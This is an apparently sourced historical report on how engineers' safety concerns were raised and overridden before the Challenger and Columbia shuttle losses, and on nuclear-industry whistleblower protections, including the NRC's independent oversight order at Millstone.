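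Thiokol and Marshall also briefed NASA headquarters in detail on 19 August. They identified the lack of a good backup seal as the most critical problem but concluded that it was safe to keep flying. In December Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although nobody had solved it. Brian Russell, the Thiokol manager who drafted the request, said he did so "because I was asked to do it." The system listed the problem as closed on 23 January, five days before the launch. Mulloy told the Commission that this entry was an error.

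### The evening of 27 January 1986

When Ebeling learned how cold the night would be, he called the engineers together, then telephoned Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. McDonald told him to bring in Lund and to make sure this was an engineering decision and not a program manager's. The first conference call with Marshall began at 5:45 p.m. After it, Judson Lovingood, a NASA manager, thought Thiokol wanted a delay and suggested alerting Arnold Aldrich, who ran the whole shuttle program. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol was only raising questions.

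The main call started at 8:45 p.m., with 34 people at three sites. Boisjoly explained that cold rubber hardens and fills a gap more slowly, and compared it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. When someone asked him to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't, but that the cold was "away from goodness". Lund then recommended, on Thiokol's behalf, not launching until the O-rings reached 53°F. Joe Kilminster, the vice president in charge of the boosters, supported him.

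Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 flights without one. He acknowledged that he may have said the shuttle might not launch until April under such a rule. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of engineering, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

Kilminster asked for a five-minute break from the call, which lasted about thirty minutes. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued their case again, using a sketch and photographs, until they felt nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior Thiokol executive in the room, said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and "put on his management hat". Four managers, including Lund, made the decision without polling the engineers. When the call resumed, Kilminster read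 out a recommendation to launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. The NASA participants had not heard the discussion in Utah and did not know the engineers still objected.

Kilminster signed the recommendation and faxed it. McDonald, who later said he had refused to sign it himself, kept arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz at Kennedy. He raised the cold, the ice on the launch pad and the heavy seas that were driving back the ships meant to recover the boosters. They told him it was not his concern and that they would pass his points on as advice. The Rogers Commission established who had heard about the dispute before the launch:

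| Person | Position | What he heard |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Mulloy | Booster manager at Marshall | All of the main call except Thiokol's private discussion |
| Stanley Reinartz | Mulloy's superior | The same; he decided not to take the matter higher |
| William Lucas | Director of Marshall, outside the launch chain | At 7 p.m., that Thiokol had a concern; at 5 a.m., that they had resolved it |
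| Arnold Aldrich | Manager of the shuttle program | Nothing, although Mulloy and Reinartz phoned him late that night about the recovery ships |
| Jesse Moore | Head of space flight at NASA headquarters | Nothing |
| Gene Thomas | Launch director | Nothing |

Mulloy testified that no launch rule covered the temperature of the joints, so managers at his level could settle the question. Aldrich replied that the program required managers to bring critical problems to him. Thomas said that if they had had this information, they would not have launched below 53°F.

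A second contractor failed to get its doubts across the next morning. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, did not know where ice from the launch tower might fly at ignition. The president of its space transportation division told his staff to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell considered the launch unsafe. Instead, they told Aldrich that Rockwell could not assure him it was safe. NASA's engineers were used to a plain "no-go" and did not hear one. The ice did not cause the accident, and the Commission found Rockwell's advice ambiguous, but it still criticised NASA for seeming to ask a contractor to prove that a launch was unsafe. The Thiokol engineers felt they had been asked to do the same the night before.

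### What the temperature record showed

The engineers' argument rested mainly on two flights. On the flight launched at 53°F, a lot of black soot had got past the primary ring. Soot had also got past it on the flight launched at 75°F, though Boisjoly said there was less of it and it was not as dark. To someone who had not seen the hardware, the warmer flight seemed to refute the engineers' argument.

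The Commission later compared all the flights. It looked at the joints between segments, the kind that failed on Challenger. Seven earlier flights had damage there, at joint temperatures of 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. On this list alone, cold hardly seems to matter, because three of the seven flights were at 70°F or warmer. The picture changes with the undamaged flights:

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights | Damaged | Undamaged |
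|---|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 19 | 3 | 16 |

The Commission counted 20 warm flights, but one of them lost its boosters at sea, so nobody could inspect the joints. That leaves 19 warm flights and the four coldest, or 23 in all. If temperature made no difference, the four coldest would be like a random draw from the 23. Only 35 of the 8,855 possible draws consist entirely of damaged flights, so the chance that all four would be damaged is about 1 in 250. The evidence is a little weaker than that figure suggests, because anyone who divides the flights after seeing the data can choose the split that gives the most striking result.

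In 1989 the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F, Challenger's launch temperature, and would have been about 2% if NASA had waited for 60°F. *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data* (Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz, 2008) calls estimating the risk at 31°F an "enormous extrapolation", because no shuttle had flown below 53°F. If 13% is about right, the launch was likely to succeed, and a success would have given the managers one more flight to cite against the engineers.

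Later writers have disagreed about whether the engineers should have made this comparison themselves. Edward Tufte, who writes about the display of data, argued that a single graph of damage against temperature would have stopped the launch. He criticised Thiokol's 13 charts for leaving out the temperatures of 22 of the 24 flights. Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), writing with Boisjoly, answered that the engineers did not have those temperatures and had tried to get them. They also argued that Tufte's graph combined different kinds of damage, while the engineers feared that a cold ring would not seal at all. Boisjoly had a stake in this defence, but he testified that he had raised the lack of data during the call, when he said that he and Thompson had been trying since October to get data on how the rubber behaved.

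Accounts even differ on which data people discussed that night. Cherry's *Challenger*, a course handout that reprints the introduction to the statisticians' paper, says that a plot of the seven damaged flights played an important part in the call. That is hard to reconcile with charts that gave temperatures for only two flights.

The engineers also had strong physical evidence, but it was awkward for their case. In a bench test in 1985, Thompson squeezed an O-ring between two plates and then moved them apart. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not recovered after ten minutes. In a real booster the ring had well under a second to seal. But the failure at 75°F suggested that the shuttle was unsafe on mild days too, and it had flown on many. Thiokol had also fired motors on the ground at 40 to 49°F without damage to the rings. NASA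 therefore had reasons to question the 53°F limit, but much weaker reasons to trust the joint at 31°F. McDonald said that night that he could see why NASA disputed 53°F, but not how it could accept a launch below 40°F.

### Two readings of the decision

The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves at Marshall's urging, against the views of their engineers, "to accommodate a major customer". Much of the testimony supports this conclusion. NASA had already called off a launch that day because of high winds. Boisjoly had warned in July that NASA might give the contract to a competitor, and he said he felt pressured by the tone of the call. Lund admitted that he had always had to show Marshall that the boosters were ready, but that evening he found himself trying to prove they weren't. Others remembered it differently. Mason said NASA's remarks made little difference to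 him, Mulloy pointed out that Thiokol had asked for the break in the call, and Hardy had said in front of everyone that he would accept a recommendation not to launch.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, which came out on the tenth anniversary of the accident, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. In Vaughan's account, each time the boosters came back damaged, engineers and managers studied the damage, found a reason to consider it acceptable and recorded that reason as the rules required. The accepted damage then became the baseline for judging the next flight. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, the idea that Barkett and colleagues later applied to AI developers. Schedules and budgets shaped what people thought of as normal, so the managers never knowingly risked lives to keep to the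 timetable. On the evening before the launch, they asked for numbers, as they always did, but Boisjoly had only photographs and his own judgment.

Vaughan's reading explains the years before 1986 better. Thiokol's own engineers had helped write the justifications for flying, and Boisjoly told the Commission that he had been comfortable with flights in normal temperatures. Her reading fits less well with Ray and Ebeling, who never came to regard the seals as acceptable, or with the Commission's finding that Marshall broke NASA's rules by not reporting launch constraints to Aldrich's level. After its own inquiry, the House Committee on Science and Technology also mainly blamed years of poor technical decisions and thought the Commission had made too much of poor communication.

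What kind of speak-up channel would have helped depends on which reading is right. If pressure on the last evening was decisive, the engineers needed a way to reach Aldrich or Moore within hours. Formally they had one, because NASA had asked everyone involved to call with any problem about the weather. But Reinartz decided not to use it, and Boisjoly thought it was not his place to go further. He told the Commission that he had had his say and that managers had the right to decide. A rule that automatically sent any unresolved objection to Aldrich might have helped him, because it would not have depended on his choosing to call.

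If Vaughan is right, a telephone call to Aldrich could have failed because NASA had already accepted the risk. Headquarters had heard in August that the seals were a critical problem but safe to fly, and someone who shared that belief could have given the engineers a courteous, reasoned and mistaken answer. A reporting channel for this kind of problem needs a recipient who has not already approved the risk and who has the data and time to check it. Neither Thiokol nor NASA had compared seal damage with temperature across all the flights, which an independent analyst with Boisjoly's July memo and NASA's launch records could have done in an afternoon.

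### What happened to Boisjoly and McDonald

The Online Ethics Center recounts that McDonald told the Commission about the teleconference at a closed session in February 1986, after NASA's account had left out Thiokol's original advice not to launch. Both he and Boisjoly later testified at length. GlobalSpec, a trade publisher, writes that people "both praised and condemned" them for it.

Thiokol took McDonald's staff away and gave him a lesser job, and it kept Boisjoly away from NASA. When this came out in May, Rogers rebuked the company in public. Edward Markey, a congressman from Massachusetts, introduced a resolution threatening to bar Thiokol from future NASA contracts. The company gave way, put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint and made him a vice president. By that summer it was telling a House committee that it was proud of its employees' testimony.

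Boisjoly fared worse than McDonald. He felt managers and colleagues had shut him out, went on sick leave in 1986 and never returned to the company. A federal court dismissed his lawsuit against Thiokol in 1988, the same year the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him an award for his conduct. He spent much of the rest of his life lecturing on engineering ethics. McDonald kept his career because a presidential commission and a member of Congress were watching his employer, and few people who report a problem can count on that kind of scrutiny.

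### The NASA Safety Reporting System

NASA's administrator set up the NASA Safety Reporting System (NSRS) in 1987, at first for the shuttle and later for all of the agency's work. According to NASA, the Commission had recommended an anonymous way to report hazards to the agency's top safety officials. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a January 2026 filing, says only that the Commission called for a stronger safety office and that the NSRS was one result.

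NASA's reporting system is a backup for people who have reported a hazard locally and seen nothing done, or who are afraid to report it there, but people can also use it first. Anyone can mail a paper form to a post office box in Cleveland, and NASA staff and contractors can now use an online form on the agency's internal network. Two outside companies, Banner Quality Management and ARES Corporation, run the system for NASA. They remove everything that could identify the reporter and send a transcript to the safety office at headquarters, whose program manager learns of each report within 24 hours. Senior safety officials then choose an independent investigator. If the complaint is that a manager failed to act, the investigation takes place at least one level above that manager.

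As at ASRS, the contractor may contact the reporter with questions, then returns or deletes the identifying details and keeps no record. But it sends allegations of crime, fraud or waste to NASA's inspector general with the reporter's name attached. NASA also warns that work computers leave traces that the system cannot control, and suggests that anyone worried about this report by post. A nervous reporter may also care that NASA pays the companies that keep names from it, whereas pilots who report to ASRS give their names to an agency that has no power over them.

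People who file reports learn little about the outcome. Those who gave contact details get a case number and can look up a general status on a web page. Beyond that, NASA suggests they look for changes in their own workplace. An engineer in Boisjoly's position would therefore never see the reasons for a rejection or be able to answer them, though he could take the matter to a federal workplace safety office.

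It is hard to tell how much people use the system. In its 2026 filing NASA assumed 75 respondents a year, but only to estimate the paperwork burden on people outside the civil service, and the filing gives no count of actual reports. ASRS receives that many in about five hours. A backup channel should receive fewer reports than a system for everyday mistakes, so a low number alone would not show that the system is failing. NASA puts the annual cost at about $212,000 and says that reports have led to direct changes in its policies and operations and have "significantly reduced" risk. It gives no examples, and it made these claims in a request for permission to keep using the form.

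The NSRS would not have helped the Thiokol engineers on the night of 27 January, because the launch came less than 13 hours after their managers reversed their recommendation. It could have done more in the summer and autumn of 1985, when Ebeling wanted to stop shipping motors and told the wrong people. He could have written to headquarters without going through Thiokol or Marshall. But after the August briefing, the officials who received his letter might already have considered the seals safe enough to fly. The system had been open for 16 years when NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003.

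## Nuclear whistleblower law and the Millstone order, 1978 to 1999

Congress created a remedy in 1978 for engineers who lost their jobs at nuclear plants for raising safety problems, ten years before Roger Boisjoly's lawsuit failed. Before 1978, the NRC could penalise a plant for punishing an employee, but no statute provided for giving the employee the job back, according to *Nuclear Employee Safety Concerns* (1997), a report from GAO, the audit office of Congress.

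### What the Labor Department and the NRC can do

The 1978 provision, now section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act, allows the Secretary of Labor to order an employer to remedy retaliation. In 1982 the NRC added its own regulations, including 10 CFR 50.7, which covers nuclear plants. It forbids a plant or its contractors to retaliate for protected activity, which includes asking the NRC to act against the employer and helping a colleague who reports a violation or testifies. It does not protect employees who deliberately cause a violation on their own initiative, but it does protect those who break a rule on a supervisor's orders. ASAP does not protect an airline mechanic who reports doing the same. Since 1990 the NRC has also banned employment and settlement agreements that discourage people from reporting.

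| | Department of Labor | NRC |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To compensate the worker | To correct the company |
| What it can impose | Reinstatement, back pay, damages, legal fees, a cleared personnel file | Notices of violation, fines, orders |
| Who makes the case | The worker, at a hearing | The NRC, from its own investigation or the Labor Department's findings |
| Main weakness in the early 1990s | Years of delay | A limit of $100,000 for a single act of retaliation |

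Congress strengthened section 211 in 1992. Workers got 180 days to file a complaint instead of 30, and they had to show only that raising a concern was a contributing factor in the employer's action against them. Congress also made explicit that the law covered people who had complained only to their employer, as Boisjoly had. A worker who won before a judge could get the job back while the Secretary of Labor reviewed the decision.

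Workers who complained of retaliation still faced a slow and expensive procedure, which *Reassessment of the NRC's Program for Protecting Allegers Against Retaliation* (Lieberman, Greeves and colleagues, 1994) described for the NRC. By law the Labor Department had 30 days to investigate a complaint, but it took about 80 on average and sometimes more than a year. The office responsible handled over 60,000 complaints a year, only about 100 of them about retaliation, so most of its investigators had little experience of such cases. After the investigation, either side had five days to appeal to an administrative law judge. Workers had to argue at that hearing without the department's help, even if its investigators had found in their favour, and some mortgaged their homes to pay for the case.

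The judge's decision was only a recommendation to the Secretary, who took another 15 months on average to make it final. The Labor Department's inspector general called the office that prepared these final decisions a "burial ground". According to GAO, the office's 26 oldest cases had waited an average of seven and a half years. The department had cleared that backlog by 1997, though GAO still thought its decisions took too long.

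Labor's delays also weakened the NRC's enforcement. To avoid duplicating work, the agency usually waited for the Secretary's final decision before penalising a plant. It had only five years to impose a fine, and in some cases the time ran out. In 1992 it began to act on the judge's decision instead. By December 1993 it had taken 40 enforcement actions for retaliation, 23 of them with fines. In one case it fined a company $80,000 and barred it from using the responsible manager in licensed work without NRC approval. But Lieberman and colleagues acknowledged that a fine hurt the owner of a power reactor mainly through bad publicity. They proposed raising the limit to $500,000 a day, which a later NRC review found unnecessary.

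Overall, they concluded that employees who suffered retaliation were "in many respects, responsible for providing their own protection". A worker who knew this might reasonably decide to say nothing.

### The first concerns programs

Companies could not speed up the Labor Department, but they could give employees a way to raise concerns before a dispute reached it. In 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, hired an outside firm to interview workers at its unfinished Watts Bar plant. The workers raised several thousand concerns, which suggests that many had been waiting for someone outside their chain of command to ask.

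By the early 1990s many nuclear companies had an employee concerns program. Some were little more than a publicised contact, while others had investigators and formal procedures. Companies had a practical reason to start one, since it gave them a chance to correct a problem before the NRC became involved. A concern that went straight to the NRC could be expensive. At the Peach Bottom plant, for example, concerns about inattentive control-room operators led the NRC to order a shutdown.

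Workers could see that an office which alerts a company to problems early can also reveal early who is complaining. The NRC (2020) has released the record of an inquiry into whether one utility's managers had used their "quality first" program to suppress employees' concerns. The investigators could not establish any wrongdoing, but a worker deciding whether to trust such an office has far less information than a federal investigator.

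Concerns taken to the NRC could still reach the company, because the agency's policy was to refer as many allegations as possible to the plant for resolution. It first considered the need to protect the person's identity. When the 1993 review team asked for comments, people who had brought concerns to the agency objected to this policy. According to the NRC (1999), they also feared the agency would reveal their names, and complained that it was slow and told them little about what was happening.

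### The policy statement of May 1996

Lieberman and colleagues made 47 recommendations, and one of the main ones was that the NRC publish a statement of what it expected from plants. The NRC responded with *Freedom of Employees in the Nuclear Industry To Raise Safety Concerns* (1996). In it, the NRC asks companies to maintain a safety-conscious work environment, in which staff feel free to raise concerns with their managers and the NRC, and get a prompt answer. It suggests a concerns program, an ombudsman or an open-door policy as alternatives to the normal chain of command, but requires none of them.

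Taylor (1996) sets out the NRC staff's case for a policy rather than a rule in the memo *Policy Statement, "Freedom of Employees in the Nuclear Industry"*. The staff argued that prescriptive requirements cannot produce a healthy environment, because it depends on management and has to grow from within each company. The National Nuclear Safety Network, an advocacy group, replied that the NRC already had a rule against retaliation and only needed to enforce it strictly. It wanted automatic sanctions for managers who retaliated, like those for nuclear workers who fail a drug test. Taylor answered that a drug test gives a clear result, whereas proving retaliation nearly always takes a long investigation and circumstantial evidence.

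Taylor's answer is a good objection to automatic punishment but a weaker one to rules in general. The NRC could not order managers to welcome bad news, but it could have required every plant to have an independent concerns office, keep names confidential and pay for regular outside surveys, all of which an inspector can check. The nuclear industry had opposed even the draft policy as too prescriptive and argued that parts of it amounted to new requirements. The final version moved toward the industry's position. Lieberman and colleagues had wanted the NRC to advocate a "holding period", during which a worker who alleged retaliation would keep their pay and benefits until someone had looked into the case. The NRC instead described this as an option that it did not expect companies to adopt.

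The statement's awkward treatment of employees who bypass their employer came out of a disagreement between the NRC and the Labor Department. In 1994 the Secretary of Labor ruled that a company could not fire a worker for refusing to tell managers about concerns he had chosen to take to the NRC. The NRC's chairman wrote to the Secretary, insisting that employees also had a duty to inform their employer. The NRC wrote this duty into its draft policy, then deleted it after the Labor Department and others objected. In the final text, the NRC warns companies that it will look closely at any case in which they punish someone for going to the NRC first.

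When the NRC published the policy in May 1996, all three reactors at Millstone were already shut down. The NRC would soon order Millstone to do much of what it had declined to require of other plants.

### Millstone before the order

Northeast Utilities owned the Millstone plant in Waterford, Connecticut, and ran it through a subsidiary, Northeast Nuclear Energy Company. George Galatis, an engineer at Northeast Utilities, objected to the way Unit 1 handled its used fuel. Used fuel stays hot for years, so plants keep it in a deep pool of cooled water. Galatis found that Unit 1 routinely moved its entire core into the pool during refuelling, although the safety analysis behind its licence assumed it would normally move only part of the core. He argued the point inside the company, then took it to the NRC, and in August 1995 formally petitioned the agency to act. *Time* magazine made this its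 cover story on 4 March 1996 and reported that NRC staff had known about the practice for years.

An NRC investigation record, with the employee's name redacted, describes how the company handled one employee's concerns about spent fuel. The employee wrote to an executive that the company's responses were unsatisfactory and that the next step might be "definitive action, possibly with the NRC". The employee later wrote that a task force was not addressing the concerns either, and then went to both the company's concerns program and the NRC. The concerns program became involved only after the dispute with management had seriously deteriorated.

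*Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3* (Callan, 1998) reports that in the autumn of 1995 NRC staff found potential violations in how the company refuelled Unit 1 and ran the pool's cooling systems. Unit 1 shut down for refuelling on 4 November, and in December the NRC told the company that before restarting the unit it must explain how it would keep to its licence in future. The company began to find similar discrepancies elsewhere. It shut Unit 2 on 20 February 1996 because debris might have clogged valves in an emergency cooling system, and Unit 3 on 30 March because some valves did not meet NRC requirements. In June the NRC put Millstone in the worst category of its watch list, so no unit could restart without a vote of the commissioners.

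According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017), separate investigations by the owner, a contractor and the NRC found that workers had feared retaliation if they reported problems. The NRC was more cautious in 1996, when it wrote that "some employees" appeared to have been reluctant to do so. Fear can't be the only reason so many faults had built up, because Millstone workers had taken an average of 42 allegations a year to the NRC. The NRC had substantiated many of them and penalised the company, which still had not corrected the underlying problems.

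The company had also identified its own problems repeatedly. An internal task group reported in August 1991 that employees and managers lacked respect and trust for each other. A contractor found in May 1995 that the old culture had not gone away. In January 1996 another internal team concluded that managers tended to punish people who raised concerns, and that a lack of support from executives had undermined the concerns program. It added that Millstone still had many of its old problems because the company had not carried out the earlier recommendations effectively. In December 1995 the NRC set up its own review, which covered ten years of complaints. Callan wrote of the review, "None of the findings of the team were new."

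The NRC's reviewers also examined their own agency. In response, the NRC (1997) planned measures including more training in handling allegations, with senior managers taking part, and standard letters to make sure that it had understood a person's concerns. A nuclear advisory council of the State of Connecticut listed the failure of both Northeast Utilities and the NRC to respond to employees "in a timely and appropriate manner" among the issues it had taken up.

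### What the NRC ordered in October 1996

The NRC (1996) released its review on 24 October 1996 and issued an order the same day. The NRC's *Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight* (1996) set out what had to happen before any Millstone unit could restart:

1. Within 60 days the company had to submit, and begin to carry out, a plan for dealing with employees' safety concerns and preventing retaliation.
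2. Within 30 days it had to propose an outside organisation to oversee that plan. Nobody on the outside team could have worked on the activities it would be overseeing, and the NRC had to approve the choice.
3. Within 30 days of its approval, the overseer had to write its own plan, which also needed NRC approval. It would audit how the company handled concerns, investigate alleged retaliation where necessary and survey employees.
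4. The overseer had to report at least quarterly to the NRC and the company at the same time, so that the company could not edit the findings first. The company had to answer every recommendation.
5. Oversight would continue until the company's performance satisfied the NRC that it had corrected the original problems.

The NRC did not want the overseer to become another complaints office. If a worker brought the overseer a safety concern, it was supposed to encourage the worker to go to the company or, failing that, to the NRC. If the worker refused both, the overseer had to pass the concern to the NRC. It could withhold the worker's name from the company but not from the NRC.

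The company proposed Little Harbor Consultants, whose members included the former coordinator of a concerns program at the South Texas nuclear plant and a lawyer who specialised in wrongful dismissal. The NRC interviewed each member by telephone and asked the company and the consultants to certify under oath that they were financially independent of each other. The company's contract also barred Little Harbor from any other work for Northeast Utilities until a year after the order ended, so that it would have no reason to favour the company in the hope of future work. The NRC approved the oversight plan in July 1997, almost nine months after the order.

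Meanwhile a task force of volunteers from the workforce designed a new concerns program. Three or four people had worked full-time on concerns before the order, and by April 1998 about 25 did, many of them contractors. An interviewer wrote down each concern and checked the wording with the person who had raised it. If the office could not resolve a concern quickly, it classified the concern by importance and assigned an investigator, who kept the person informed. A separate panel of employees monitored the program, reported to the head of the nuclear business and had to give its own approval for a restart.

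The company still mishandled personnel cases while the reforms were under way. In the summer of 1997 it disciplined present and former members of its training department, and took action against two contractors who worked on motor-operated valves. It later decided that the action against the contractors was inappropriate and reversed it. Little Harbor investigated both cases. Afterwards the company set up an executive board to review any written reprimand, suspension, demotion or dismissal before it took effect, for contractors as well as employees. This was probably the most useful reform for someone afraid of retaliation, because the other remedies all came after the person had been harmed.

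### What the overseer measured

The company wrote its own four criteria for restart, but the overseer, Little Harbor, assessed whether it met them. The company had to show that employees were willing to raise concerns, that managers resolved them effectively, that the concerns program worked for people who were not satisfied with their managers' response, and that managers could find and fix parts of the site where the environment was poor. Little Harbor judged these against 12 attributes of a strong safety culture, grading each on a five-step colour scale from red to green, and presented its grades at public meetings near the plant.

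Little Harbor interviewed 239 workers in June and July 1997 and 298 in February 1998, from every department. It also read case files and sat in on meetings. In July 1997 it reported that the new concerns program did not follow its own manual and that some employees had lost confidence in it. By December it considered the program effective. Of the people Little Harbor had most recently contacted, 88% said they would use the program again. That figure is encouraging, but it excludes workers who had been too afraid to use the program.

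The counts of concerns and allegations, which Callan reported as they stood in April 1998, are harder evidence:

| | 1996 | 1997 | January and February 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerns raised with the company | 96 | 199 | 47 |
| Of these, substantiated | 53 | 109 | not reported |
| Allegations made to the NRC | 71 | 74 | 10 |
| Of these, substantiated | 14 | 10 | not reported |

Concerns raised inside the company doubled in a year, while the share that the company judged to be justified stayed at about 55%. That share should have fallen if the publicity had merely encouraged trivial complaints. The NRC read 18 of the case files and found the company's conclusions well supported. Allegations to the NRC did not fall in 1997, and Millstone had more of them than any other US nuclear plant. The NRC staff argued that a company urging its workers to speak up should expect allegations to stay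 high for a while, and that workers were now taking far more concerns to the company than to the NRC.

Other indicators were less reliable. In mid-1997 the company listed 33 "focus areas", parts of the site where the working environment had problems, and by March 1998 it listed only nine. But it had stopped listing new problems that it caught early. The NRC accepted the change and noted that the number might no longer mean much. In surveys, employees' average rating of their managers' leadership rose from 4.71 to 5.80 on an eight-point scale in the year to November 1997, with nearly all of the gain in the first seven months.

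Little Harbor made about 111 recommendations. By April 1998 the company had answered all but four. Little Harbor was satisfied with 67 of the answers, though it wanted to keep monitoring the company's action on 24 of those, and it was still evaluating the other 40. It nevertheless judged the company ready on all four criteria, and noted that the effort was using an "extraordinary level of resources."

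### Restart and the end of the order

On 15 June 1998 the commissioners authorised Unit 3 to restart, and it did so in July, after about 27 months shut down. Unit 2 was still shut in January 1999, after nearly 35 months, and Unit 1 never ran again. The NRC had fined the company $2.1 million, then a record, for accumulated safety problems. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, repair costs and lost income from the idle reactors nearly bankrupted Northeast Utilities. The $100,000 limit on the penalty for an act of retaliation looks trivial beside those losses. The order had force because the company needed permission to restart.

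In January 1999 the NRC staff recommended ending the oversight (Travers, 1999, *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight*). Surveys showed that the overwhelming majority of employees were willing to raise concerns, and allegations to the NRC had dropped substantially over the previous four to five months. Some of that drop may have had little to do with Millstone, because allegations to the NRC from all sources fell by 41% between fiscal years 1997 and 1999. The agency attributed the national decline mainly to better managers and better concerns programs at reactor sites.

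Travers admitted that there was "still some fragility". The company was reorganising its management, the employees' panel was waiting for a new role, and the personnel department was due to take over part of the concerns program's work. The company promised regular outside audits and wanted Little Harbor to do them, which meant dropping the one-year ban on further work. The NRC staff agreed because they considered Little Harbor suitably critical and some local residents wanted it to stay. That was reasonable in this case, but it set a poor precedent, because a ban on future work keeps an overseer independent only if the overseer expects it to be enforced.

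The order ended in 1999. Commissioner Merrifield cited the planned audits among his reasons for voting to close it, according to the NRC's voting record (1999). When the staff recommended closing it, the NRC had not yet decided on penalties over the treatment of the valve contractors in 1997, and did not expect to until the commissioners had dealt with the order.

On 6 April 1999 the NRC (1999) announced that Northeast Nuclear Energy Company had discriminated against three employees who had raised safety concerns. It took action against the company and a former vice president, and sent letters of reprimand to four other managers. The case numbers date the investigations to 1996 and 1997. The NRC made these findings only after its inspector general had questioned how NRC staff handled dismissals at the company and an independent team had re-examined the cases. The team used guidance from the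 NRC's lawyers that writing down a safety concern, or raising it with someone inside the company, could be enough to count as protected activity.

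## Columbia in 2003 and formal dissent at NASA

When the space shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, NASA had the headquarters safety office and confidential reporting system it had created after losing Challenger. It also had posters telling staff, "If it's not safe, say so." About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle's fuel tank and hit the front edge of the left wing. As Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, very hot air entered the wing through the damage and melted its structure. The shuttle broke up 16 minutes before its scheduled landing, killing all seven crew members.

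The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reproduces emails, logs and meeting transcripts from the 16 days of the flight. On the second day, engineers noticed that foam had struck the wing during launch. They asked for photographs of it, but NASA never obtained any.

### Three requests for photographs

The engineers who reviewed the launch films had never seen such a large piece of debris hit a shuttle so late in its climb. No camera gave a clear view of the impact, partly because one had a badly maintained lens and was out of focus. The US military could photograph the shuttle in orbit, and NASA managers received three requests for its help.

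| Date | Who asked | Whom they asked | What that manager did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 January | Bob Page, head of the group reviewing the films | Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager in Florida | Called a military representative on 22 January |
| 21 January | Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance | Lambert Austin, a shuttle manager in Houston | Called another military office |
| 21 January | Rodney Rocha, co-leader of the team analysing the damage | Paul Shack, an engineering manager in Houston | Told Rocha the next day that the shuttle program was not asking for outside images |

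On the morning of 22 January Austin told Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, about the calls to the military. Ham asked several people whether they had a "requirement" for images, and none of them did. She did not ask the team analysing the damage. A NASA liaison officer then cancelled the request, less than 90 minutes after NASA had made it.

Ham later said she had not known that the team wanted images. According to notes the board obtained, she said at the time that NASA couldn't do anything about damage even if images showed it. She also worried that turning the shuttle for a photograph would interrupt the crew's experiments. Nobody in charge of the mission had the security clearance to know how good the military's images could be, and the board found no evidence that anyone had tried to find out.

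That afternoon Rocha drafted an email calling the refusal "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)" and reminding his managers of the safety posters. He printed it and showed it to a colleague but never sent it. He later said that he did not want to jump the chain of command, and that having raised the matter with Shack, he would defer to management's judgment. Roger Boisjoly had given much the same reason for not taking his objections further in 1986.

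The next day Barbara Conte, who worked in mission operations, offered to pursue the request by another route. Rocha declined, because he thought the same managers would have to approve it and he had no new data to persuade them. Conte raised his concern anyway with a flight director, who checked with a colleague and wrote back, "I consider it to be a dead issue."

NASA's most senior safety official heard about the possible request for images on 22 January and deferred to the shuttle managers. On 29 January another headquarters official accepted a military offer to take images, but only at low priority, because the managers had already decided that the foam strike was harmless.

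### Proving that the shuttle was in danger

A manager at United Space Alliance had told Rocha's co-leader, Pam Madera, that NASA would seek images only for a "mandatory need". When the board asked team members what this meant, most of them shrugged. They had to show that the damage was serious before they could get the photographs they needed to assess it. The board called this an inversion of the burden of proof and suggested that a manager should have said, "Prove to me that Columbia has not been harmed."

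Without photographs, the team relied on a formula called Crater, which estimates how deeply debris will dig into the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Boeing had calibrated it with pieces of up to 3 cubic inches, and the foam was about 400 times larger. The engineer who ran the formula had used it only twice before and had reservations about using it here. Crater predicted a gouge deeper than the tiles. The team discounted the result because Crater had overestimated damage in tests with small pieces and did not account for the tiles' stronger lower layer. For the carbon panels on the front edge of the wing, where the foam had hit, the engineers extrapolated from tests with small pieces of ice.

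On 24 January so many engineers came to hear the team's findings that some had to stand in the hallway. The team stressed how uncertain its analysis was, but concluded that it did not show a danger to the flight. At a meeting an hour later, Ham's team heard a short verbal summary, but the foam does not appear in the official minutes.

Rocha eventually accepted the analysis. On 26 January, after talking to two Boeing analysts, he wrote to his managers that there was no safety issue for the rest of the flight. He and other engineers still wanted the photographs, but by then nobody on the team was telling managers that the shuttle was in danger. This failure differed from the one before Challenger's launch, when engineers had recommended a delay. Columbia's managers had refused the engineers the evidence they needed to form a sound opinion. Some team members told investigators that they had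 feared ridicule if they pressed their doubts.

### A safety office that depended on the shuttle program

After Challenger, the Rogers Commission asked for a safety office that had direct authority across NASA and was independent of the programs it checked. NASA opened an office in July 1986 but did not give its head that authority. Safety staff at NASA's centres still got most of their money from the programs they oversaw, including the shuttle program. GAO criticised this arrangement in 1990, and in 1999 a review team that NASA appointed after several close calls found that safety staff were still not independent enough.

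The board found that one division chief in Houston represented his centre, the shuttle program and headquarters on safety. He was supposed to independently assess his own work before each launch. Safety staff attended the meetings about the foam, but the board described them as "largely silent".

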